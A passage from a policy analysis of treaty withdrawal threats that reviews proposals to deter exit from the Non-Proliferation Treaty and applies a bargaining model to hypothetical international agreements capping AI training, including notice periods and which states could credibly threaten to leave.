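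However, a concession is worth less to the state if enforcers can withdraw it too easily. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that coercion succeeds only if the target believes both the threat and the promise that the pressure will stop if it complies. The United States gave Iranian leaders good reason to doubt such promises when it left the 2015 nuclear deal, which may help explain why calling the bluff brought no compliance in 2025 or 2026.

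Sometimes the enforcers can continue and let the waiting period run. South Africa, Gambia and Hungary all revoked their notices of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, although the court had conceded nothing. This approach depends on domestic politics that enforcers don't control, and it failed to keep Burundi and the Philippines in. It also works better for a court that can still try past crimes than for an inspectorate that would lose its access on the day of exit.

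The sample is too small to rank these conditions. All five weapons cases in the table come from two countries under one treaty, and the conditions tend to occur together. In September 2025 Iran had recently been bombed, had Russian and Chinese support, and faced European governments that were about to lose snapback for good. Any of these could have affected Iran's decision to stay in the treaty or the Europeans' decision to go ahead with snapback, and no other case in the table differs from this one in only one condition.

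## Proposals to weaken exit threats under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea announced its exit from the NPT in January 2003, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. By then, several governments had proposed rules to make future threats to leave less effective. In the bargaining model, such a rule can raise x, the state's loss from leaving, or lower d, the enforcers' loss if the state leaves.

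### A standing Security Council resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt headed the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the treaty. In *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Goldschmidt (2006) called on the Security Council to adopt in advance a generic, binding resolution that would apply whenever the IAEA found a state in non-compliance. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Goldschmidt, 2018) details a later version that covers both non-compliance and withdrawal.

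After a finding of non-compliance, the IAEA could ask the UN Security Council for a resolution giving inspectors wider access for a limited time. The state would also have to suspend all its nuclear fuel work and sign a separate safeguards agreement for each of its plants. If the IAEA's Director General could not report within 60 days that the state was complying, the Council would meet at once to consider sanctions.

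The UN Security Council would decide in advance that any notice of withdrawal from the NPT is a threat to international peace and security. The UN Charter requires a finding of this kind before the Council can impose sanctions. When a state gave notice, the Council would meet immediately to choose measures that would start on the day the withdrawal took effect. According to Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Goldschmidt also suggested a narrower trigger in 2020, under which a notice would count as a threat to peace only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation of its safeguards obligations.

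Under any of these versions, the Council would still have to vote on sanctions, and a permanent member could veto them. To address this, Goldschmidt proposes that the five permanent members declare that none of them intends to cast the only veto against sanctions on a departing state. The declaration would not be legally binding, and it would not cover a case in which two of them objected.

The withdrawal rule would therefore raise x by making a penalty quicker and more likely, but the penalty would remain uncertain. The non-compliance rule could backfire on its own. It demands far more of a state than ordinary inspection does, so it raises c, the state's loss from staying under enforcement, and gives the state more reason to leave. Goldschmidt's best argument is probably that governments will find it easier to agree on a standard response before they know which country it will affect.

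### Safeguards that outlast membership

A state that leaves the NPT today can make weapons with material and plants that the IAEA used to inspect, and Goldschmidt points out that this would not break any treaty. In 2005 Luxembourg proposed on behalf of the European Union that everything a state had developed for peaceful purposes while in the NPT should remain under safeguards after it left. Germany and France had made similar proposals the year before.

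Goldschmidt would do this with the older type of safeguards agreement, which covers a particular facility and does not depend on NPT membership. Such an agreement would be inactive while the standard one was in force, and would involve little more than some paperwork. He wants the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, to require one before any sale of equipment or technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. He also wants the group's members to accept such agreements for their own enrichment and separation plants. Every NPT member without nuclear weapons that runs such plants, except Iran, would then be covered.

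This rule mainly lowers d, because the enforcers would keep some inspection rights after the state left. But it would do so only if the state honoured the surviving obligation, and North Korea ordered inspectors out in December 2002 while its standard safeguards agreement was still in force. In the earlier example, d was 8 if all inspection ended and 3 if some continued. If the enforcers saw only a one-in-five chance that the state would let inspectors stay, d would average 7, and the highest chance of exit they could accept would rise only from 0.2 to 0.22.

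The rule might also raise x a little. A state that expelled inspectors after leaving the treaty would be breaking an agreement that still bound it, giving other governments a stronger case for sanctions.

### Returning equipment

Suppliers can reserve the right in a sales contract to demand their reactors, fuel and equipment back if the buyer leaves the NPT. Since 1978, American law has required a similar right in agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons, but that right applies after a nuclear explosion or the end of the buyer's IAEA safeguards agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines also provide for fallback arrangements, under which a state that has left the treaty would return what it had bought, sign a new agreement with the IAEA or admit inspectors from the exporting country. Goldschmidt thinks it unrealistic to expect any of this from a government that has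 just expelled the IAEA.

A return clause would raise x by putting the country's nuclear industry at risk, and would lower d if dangerous items were returned. Returning equipment such as a reactor that has been running for ten years would be difficult, but suppliers could cut off fuel and spare parts without the departed state's help. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all countries to stop nuclear cooperation with any state that left the treaty.

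A clause that lets a supplier demand its equipment back can discourage an exit only if the supplier holds back at least part of the demand until the buyer leaves the treaty. If the supplier demands everything back as soon as the IAEA finds a breach, the buyer loses the equipment whether it stays or leaves, so the penalty no longer gives it a reason to stay.

### Earlier breaches and emergency meetings

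Another proposal is to affirm that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. This would change very little, because states already have that responsibility under the Vienna Convention's general rule. It would mainly make it harder for a violator to claim that leaving had settled the matter.

The NPT has no governing body that can meet at short notice, and its review conferences normally take place every five years. At the 2005 conference, Canada proposed letting members hold an emergency session if a state gave notice of withdrawal. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by the eleven countries of the Vienna Group of Ten, makes a looser suggestion. It says members should give any withdrawal "urgent political attention" and try to change the state's mind, including by addressing its "legitimate security needs".

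A meeting to dissuade a state from leaving would not directly change x or d. It could help governments agree on penalties during the three-month notice period, but it would also give the departing state an audience for its demands, which might help that state if it wanted concessions.

### Resolution 1887

The Security Council took up several of these ideas in September 2009, at a summit chaired by President Barack Obama. It unanimously adopted resolution 1887, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009).

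| Paragraph | What it does | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Promises that the Council will take up any notice of withdrawal without delay | "Undertakes" |
| 17 | Confirms responsibility for breaches committed before withdrawal | "Affirms" |
| 18 | Asks suppliers to secure a right of return if the buyer leaves its safeguards agreement or the IAEA Board finds it in non-compliance | "Encourages" |
| 20 | Asks suppliers to require that safeguards continue on what they sold, and on nuclear material made with it | "Urges" |

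These provisions are weak deterrents to withdrawal, although the White House said they would deter it. The Council promised to discuss a notice of withdrawal but named no penalty, and it left the conditions of sale to each exporting country. Goldschmidt adds that the resolution is not legally binding, because the Council did not adopt it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and that paragraph 20 does not cover plants and material a country has made for itself.

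No state has given notice since, so the promise in paragraph 17 remains untested. The Council had earlier been slow to act on North Korea's withdrawal. It first demanded a retraction in October 2006, after the nuclear test and more than three years after the announcement. It repeated the demand in June 2009, in the resolution reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*.

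### The review conferences

According to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, the Obama administration went to the UN Security Council partly because such a text would have been hard to get through the NPT's own review conferences. Those conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so a member that might want to leave one day can block a rule against leaving.

In 2005 the United States wanted tougher penalties for withdrawing from the treaty, and Carnegie Endowment (2005) found its position close to the European Union's. But the treaty's review conference that year spent much of its time on procedure and ended without an agreed text on any substantive issue.

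The 2010 conference agreed on a final document with a 64-point action plan, but none of the points dealt with withdrawal. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 members had what the Vienna Group of Ten calls "useful discussions" on withdrawal, but Russia blocked the final document because of its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, considers resolution 1887 the only action to result from these proposals.

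For the 2026 conference, the Vienna Group proposed principles that included continuing safeguards, liability for earlier breaches and standard return clauses. The conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third failure in a row. Lederer (2026) reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* that the United States and Iran had clashed over Iran's nuclear programme and that the chair did not say who had blocked consensus.

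Withdrawal does not seem to have been among the main disputes at the conference, although a bill to leave the treaty was before Iran's parliament at the time. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* covers the disputes over an early draft, from nuclear testing to attacks on power plants, and does not mention any rule on withdrawal. Elbahtimy (2026) does not mention one either in *One Day To Go*, which analyzes a draft from the conference's last days. That draft included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Read literally, "never" would apply even after a withdrawal, but a conference document could not have bound Iran to this by itself.

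### The objections

Article X calls withdrawal a right that each party has "in exercising its national sovereignty". Supporters of new rules accept that right. The Vienna Group's principles begin by stating it, and Goldschmidt's *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (2020) says it is impossible to deny and proposes only to dissuade states from using it. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) argue that Article X's conditions qualify the right, but the withdrawing state itself judges whether it meets them.

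Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, object that the treaty is already unequal. According to Ford, who rejects their argument, they say that states without nuclear weapons have renounced them, while the five recognised nuclear powers have kept theirs and failed to disarm as they promised. The treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and some of them believe disarmament was owed partly in return for that too. The objectors argue that making exit harder would lock the weaker side into a bargain that the stronger side was not keeping. Ford says that limiting the penalties to states that have broken the treaty has not won these governments over.

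Their complaint about disarmament has some support from outside the movement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure of the 2026 conference partly to the nuclear powers' resistance to discussing disarmament seriously. The complaint is a weaker objection to penalties for a state that secretly broke the treaty, since that breach would also harm its neighbours without nuclear weapons.

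Ford accepts part of the objection that new conditions would rewrite the treaty. He thinks it unfair to change the terms after countries have joined relying on an exit clause, and he can imagine a good reason to leave, such as an American ally facing invasion after its security guarantees had collapsed. He says the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion made clear that even using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. This overstates the opinion, because the court said it could not reach a definite conclusion on such a case.

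The objection that a proposal rewrites the treaty applies most strongly to a Security Council resolution that would treat every withdrawal notice as a threat to peace. It applies much less to return clauses and facility agreements, which bind a state only if it signs them, though a buyer with no other supplier may feel it has little choice but to sign.

### Would the rules have helped against Iran?

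Russia and China have supported some such measures by voting for resolution 1887. Ford argues that they tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. According to Goldschmidt, China's stated reason for shielding North Korea was that harsh sanctions might bring down its government, send refugees into China and put American troops on the Chinese border. Arms Control Today reported that in September 2026 the two countries said the Board's referral of Iran "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter.

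Goldschmidt's resolution would probably have made little difference that month. Iran had not given notice of withdrawal, so the withdrawal rule would not have applied. If Iran had given notice, his proposed declaration would have restrained Russia or China acting alone, but not the two together. Snapback was stronger because a veto could not stop it, yet Russia and China still refused to recognise the sanctions it restored. The Council might have accepted a standing rule between 2006 and 2010, when both countries voted for sanctions on Iran. The rule would then have made Iran's later threats somewhat riskier, but not by much once both countries had sided with Iran.

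Lasting safeguards were more likely to help. In March 2014 Goldschmidt privately urged American officials to make the nuclear deal require a separate safeguards agreement for each Iranian facility, but the final deal did not. He finds it hard to see how Iran could have objected, given its leader's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Iran could have replied that nobody was asking other members for the same, much like the Non-Aligned complaint.

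With those agreements in place, Zarif's January 2020 threat to leave the treaty would have put less at risk, because inspectors would have kept a legal right to visit Iran's plants after an exit. The three European governments might still have delayed, since they wanted to save the deal. By 2026 the agreements would have mattered less, because Iran was already keeping inspectors out of the bombed facilities, even though its existing safeguards agreement required it to admit them.

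Return clauses would have had little effect on Iran's enrichment, which relied on centrifuges it made itself. They could have covered the Bushehr power station, but only Russia, as the supplier, could have demanded anything back.

Ford's alternative would bypass the UN Security Council. Like-minded countries would pass laws imposing sanctions on any state that left the NPT after violating it, and would announce the sanctions in advance. Such laws could work against a state that trades heavily with those countries. Iran was already under American, European and restored UN sanctions, so there was less left to threaten it with.

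All these measures would probably have more effect on a country that has not yet bought its main nuclear plants. Ford lists Saudi Arabia and Turkey among the governments that have threatened to leave the treaty, although the remarks he cites were about acquiring nuclear weapons. Exporting countries could make lasting safeguards a condition of sale without asking the Security Council, but a strict supplier might lose the contract to a less strict one. According to Ford, only the United States and Japan required even the Additional Protocol, while China, France, Russia and South Korea did not.

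## Which states could credibly threaten to leave an AI agreement

In early December 2026, no AI treaty with binding inspections was known to be in force, so no state could yet threaten to leave one. Judgments about which states could make such a threat are inferences from proposals, current technology and the record of other treaties.

The existing arrangements are voluntary or consist of talks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies would police themselves, the Associated Press reported. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries would also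 set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that this work had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release. In the latest known exchange, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)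 cites a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that Xi had called for AI to stay under human control.

None of these arrangements is known to limit what either country may build or to allow inspections. A government would lose little by leaving them, but it would gain hardly any leverage by threatening to leave.

### A cap on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese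 model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover any new training run of that size.

Members would also have to put any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. On that wording, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory without threatening to leave. Threats to leave would matter more in disputes over monitoring declared data centres.

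The draft lets a state leave on twelve months' notice but requires it to give up its AI chips first. Other members should assume that a state determined to leave might keep the chips.

When North Korea left the NPT, the other members stayed. If the United States or China left an agreement to cap AI, the other would probably resume training too, to avoid falling behind. Either exit could therefore end the agreement, so d, the others' loss in the bargaining model, is high for both countries. Their threats differ mainly in x, the state's own loss from leaving, which depends on how each would fare in a renewed race.

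### How far behind China is

Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* gave the lowest figure, four months, in September, citing a Mozilla report. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published on 1 December, gives six and a half. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the highest figure on 27 November, reporting that the gap might grow to nine months. The leading American model then scored 65 on an index that combines many tests, and the leading Chinese model scored 47.

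Some accounts are much more favourable to China. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, said that a Chinese model released in July had practically matched the American company Anthropic's best model. These claims may be true of particular tests, since a model can come close to its rival on easy tests and still be months behind on hard ones. But China Daily is a state newspaper, and the November scores make 3 per cent hard to accept as a general measure. American companies also hold back their best models for months before release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to their lead.

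The gap in computing power is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs. Bessent said on 20 November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that China had ordered few H200s while it developed its own chips, and that China was probably "many years behind". Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals on 16 November, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases as a result.

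Chinese labs also learn from American models, partly through distillation (training one model on the output of another). ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this and similar help.

### The leader's threat

The United States could do the most with unrestrained training because it has the most AI chips. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying after his return from China that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this will see a cap as a major sacrifice and expect to gain a lot by leaving.

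Other members would also find it hard to punish the United States. They could not cut off its access to Nvidia's designs, whereas the United States already restricts what China can buy. If the United States left, the other members would lose the country whose export controls do most to keep advanced chips out of unmonitored data centres, and the cap would bind only countries that were already behind.

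But a seven-month lead is short. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States instead left a treaty and China resumed training in response, the United States would return to a race it was winning but could still lose.

The United States may lose less under a cap than its officials suppose. ChinaTalk argues that the country would lose part of its lead in an American slowdown, but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead. Both could be right, since ChinaTalk considers a slowdown, while Scher and colleagues propose a halt that might last decades. Some of the pressure to leave might also be weaker than it looks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed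 some kind of slowdown by October, according to El Financiero.

### The laggard's threat

A cap would leave China with weaker models and forbid it to train better ones. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement object to the NPT on similar grounds. China would also have less to fear from a chip embargo than it once did, because the United States already withholds its best chips. Similarly, by 2026 Iran had less to fear from new sanctions because it was already under sanctions.

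In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. But they were individuals playing a game, and a government has more to consider.

China's threat is weaker because leaving would help it much more if the United States stayed. Suppose, in an invented example, that China would lose 4 from penalties for leaving. If the United States stayed under the cap, China would gain 4 from the chance to catch up, so its net loss from leaving, x, would be 0. If the United States also resumed training, China would fall further behind and lose another 4, so x would be 8. If China would lose 5 from enforcement, it would leave only if it saw more than a 37.5 per cent chance that the United States would stay. The United States, by contrast, might gain from a renewed race even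 if China joined it. If it faced the same penalties and gained 2 from the race, its x would be 2, and it would leave whatever China did.

Even if the United States stayed, China would have no new American models to learn from and would have to advance with about a sixteenth of the computing power. Its position outside the agreement would therefore probably be worse than a seven-month gap suggests.

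On this evidence, the American threat looks stronger in late 2026, although this is a judgement that could soon go out of date. China's position would improve if Chinese-made chips got better, or if the draft's ban on research into better training methods failed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, better methods would make up for a sixteenfold shortage of computation in about two and a half years. The United States would benefit from these methods too, but China would not need to be ahead to build something dangerous.

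Both countries would also struggle to promise convincingly that they would stop, like the states close to building a nuclear bomb in Volpe's study. A government with thousands of idle chips could restart training quickly, even after receiving a concession.

### What race models assume

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in 2016. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor in the model chooses once how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning, which encourages the others to give up more. The model doesn't include a treaty, but researchers have used later models to study when a state would choose to stop.

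In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a frontrunner and a laggard that each either race or pause. Racing is faster but carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the winner takes everything, there is little doubt about the technology, and the frontrunner would win nine times in ten when both behave alike, calculations from the model's formulas show that the frontrunner prefers to pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1. The laggard will pause alongside it only if C is above about 3.7. With C at 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This is the best theoretical support for the laggard's threat to leave.

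The result changes if the two are level and C is still 2. Each then prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so an agreement could hold if both trusted it. A small gap between the United States and China may therefore make an agreement easier to keep than a large gap would, at least when both governments fear a catastrophe this much.

The model exaggerates the laggard's temptation because in it one state still wins even if both pause, and that state is usually the frontrunner. Under a cap that lasted for decades, nobody would win, so the laggard would lose less by accepting it. The model also lets each state decide only once and assumes that both see the danger the same way. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

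Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In his model the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally whoever causes it. Each competitor therefore expects the same harm from catastrophe whether it races or holds back, so even an enormous danger deters neither. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which each side chooses before the race starts and mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

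The cancellation depends on a state believing that it cannot change the risk by holding back. Under a working agreement, the United States or China could reasonably believe that it can, since its own exit would restart the race. Tan's model probably describes the period after an exit better than the decision to leave.

These models also differ on how inspections would affect exit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the longer a competitor's progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly. Inspections should reduce that temptation. But Roussel and colleagues suspect, following Armstrong and his co-authors, that a pause is more stable when states are unsure who is ahead. Inspectors would therefore do better to check that chips are not running forbidden training than to report how capable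 each country's models are.

### States that expect others to overtake them

A leading state that expected its rival to overtake it might want to use its advantage before losing it, which would fit von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding on declining states. The United States would be in that position if it came to believe that Chinese chips would soon match its own.

But a cap that works also protects a declining leader, because it bars the rival from training more capable models and overtaking that state. The leader's threat to leave would be credible mainly if it suspected that the rival was cheating or that countries outside the agreement were catching up. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between only the United States and China would last a couple of years before another country reached the same level. A declining leader would then have a strong reason to demand better inspections,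 and might threaten to leave if it did not get them. None of the nuclear cases shows an exit threat used this way, to strengthen enforcement.

Reports from November 2026 suggest a widening gap, which gives the United States little reason for such fears. But the October reports about China were favourable, which shows how quickly that impression can change.

### States with data centres or chip factories

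A small country could matter to the agreement without training any leading models. If it hosted large data centres and left, inspectors might no longer be able to track the chips inside them, and a foreign company could pay the host rent to use those chips for forbidden training.

A host country's weakness is that it depends on others for chips. When the United States tightened its rules in November, data centres in Asia had spare computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. Their host countries seem to have had little say in this. A host would have the most leverage when the chips were already inside the country, but chips go out of date, and suppliers could refuse to replace them.

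Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines have a different kind of power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. If the Netherlands left and sold to anyone, other members could eventually lose track of new production, so d would be large. The harm would take years to appear, though, because a buyer would have to build a factory and learn to run it. The Netherlands also has no leading AI programme that a cap would hold back, and it relies on the United States for its defence. Few would believe a Dutch threat to leave, but the Netherlands could probably win changes to the treaty by bargaining over its exports, because other members would need its cooperation.

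| State | Main gain from leaving | Harm to the others | Main weakness of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Could use the most computing power | Would probably end the agreement | China would resume training too |
| China | Could try to catch up | Would probably end the agreement | Has far fewer chips |
| Leader in decline | Could use its advantage while it lasts | Would probably end the agreement | A working cap protects it |
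| Host of data centres | Rent from forbidden training | Some chips outside monitoring | Suppliers can refuse new chips |
| Maker of chip equipment | More customers | Loss of control over new chips, after some years | Little to gain from unrestricted AI |

All the entries are inferences, and they leave out any special penalty for leaving.

### Fear of a shared catastrophe

A government would have much less reason to leave if it thought a renewed race might destroy its own country. It could fear this even if it expected AI to stay under human control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that there are several independent catastrophic risks, including misuse of AI that does what its owners want, so solving the control problem would not remove them all.

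The earlier bargaining example, in which the state lost 5 from enforcement and x could be anywhere from 0 to 10, can include this fear. Suppose the state thinks leaving would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100. This adds 10 to x, so the state would never leave. If it thinks leaving would add only 1 percentage point, x rises by 1 and the chance that it leaves is still 0.4.

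The enforcers' own fear has the opposite effect. If they also expect to lose another 10 from the added danger of an exit, d rises from 8 to 18, and they should give way once the chance of exit passes 0.1 instead of 0.2. Enforcers who fear the danger would therefore concede most readily to a state that does not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which low risk sustains a perpetual race between two firms and high risk rules it out. Neither result covers the case where one side thinks the risk is high and the other thinks it is low, which Roussel and colleagues leave for future work.

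Opinions on the dangers of AI differ widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Three days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning about losing control of AI, and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a ban on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

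Roussel and colleagues think that governments are growing more worried and that this makes a pause more likely. The incidents of 2026 influenced some companies, but El Financiero reported in October that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing to slow down. Public statements are a poor guide to what a government believes, because a government that wants to keep its threat to leave credible has good reason to sound less frightened than it is.

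## How an AI agreement could be designed to blunt exit threats

The drafters of an AI agreement can influence what a government would lose by leaving and how much its exit would harm the other members, but they cannot control how much it fears a catastrophe. No binding AI agreement is known to be in force, so the case for each design measure rests on proposals and the record of other treaties.

### Withdrawal articles in published proposals

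Two published draft treaties borrow the NPT's test for leaving, under which a state decides for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. One of them, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A member could leave six months after sending the UN Secretary-General a statement of the events behind its decision. The withdrawal article sets no special duties for those months or afterwards, so the state could keep its chips.

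Scher and colleagues would use a twelve-month notice period to remove a departing state's ability to train or run AI above the agreement's limits. The state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and help inspectors certify that it no longer had that ability. Scher and colleagues say that these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The treaty's technical body and members of its Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would supervise the work. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, an online version of the same draft, leaves supervision to the treaty's own agency. That seems wiser, because under the other wording China would have to let American officials help oversee the dismantling of its data centres if it left, and the United States would have to give Chinese officials the same role if it left.

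Finke (2026) recommends terms in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* but does not draft a treaty. The agreement would last five years and could be extended for two more. A member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, perhaps two more |
| Notice | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
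| Statement of reasons | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Special duties before exit | None | Give up or disable chips and chipmaking equipment | None |
| Consequences after exit | None | Other members may still act against dangerous AI projects | None |

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined, because the main legitimate reason to leave is that an outsider may catch up. But a state could still try to leave a treaty that has no exit clause, as Indonesia did with the UN. It might also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could qualify as one.

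### How long the notice period should be

Finke starts from a case in which members might need to leave. A country outside the agreement that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members would want to be free to respond before it is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, and the recommended notice period is based on that figure. The period is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. Members could accept a longer one if they had a reliable way to see such a project coming or to stop it.

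A long notice period is dangerous for the remaining members if the departing state ignores the limits while they obey them. How far that state could advance during the period depends on the speed of AI progress. One common measure is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from the research organisation METR, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the measure doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power m/4 in m months.

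| Notice | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (NPT) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 months (Finke) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months (Miotti) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months (Scher and colleagues) | 16.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

These figures give only a rough idea of the danger. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. More importantly, the trend comes from years in which companies trained freely on more and more chips. A state that kept to a cap during its notice period would progress much more slowly, and one that broke the cap would first have to gather the chips and train a model.

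The departing state would remain legally bound until its exit took effect, but this may do little to restrain it, as North Korea showed by expelling inspectors in 2002. Even a state that obeyed the cap could spend the year building power supplies and data centres to use once the cap no longer applied. Finke raises the same concern about a fixed-term agreement that AI developers expect to lapse.

Scher and colleagues give the departing state the whole year to surrender its chips. It would be safer to have the state switch off its large clusters within days of giving notice, under inspection, and remove them later. If it refused, the other members would know early that the restrictions were failing. They might then need the right to suspend some of their own limits before the year was over, although using that right could restart the race.

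If the restrictions do hold, a long notice period allows time for an election, which can bring in a government that wants to stay in the treaty. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) describes the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change. President Trump announced it in June 2017, but the treaty barred notice for its first three years and then required another year's wait. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and the United States was out for only 107 days. Hungary's return to the International Criminal Court in 2026 also depended on a long wait. Governments that don't face competitive elections are less likely to reverse a withdrawal this way.

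An AI agreement should also prevent a repeat of North Korea's one-day notice of 2003. It could treat a suspended notice of withdrawal as revoked, so that any later notice must run in full. Neither draft's withdrawal article contains such a rule. The agreement could still let a state say it is "suspending" its notice, as long as the days already passed don't count toward a later one. Without that option, a government told to revoke or leave might leave. In 1993, suspension gave North Korea and the United States a way out when a revocation was unavailable.

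### Making exit more costly

Members could agree in advance how to respond to a state that left and resumed dangerous work. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate for a proportionate attack. These measures could also be used against members and countries that had never joined, so a state would not escape them by leaving and would have less to gain from it.

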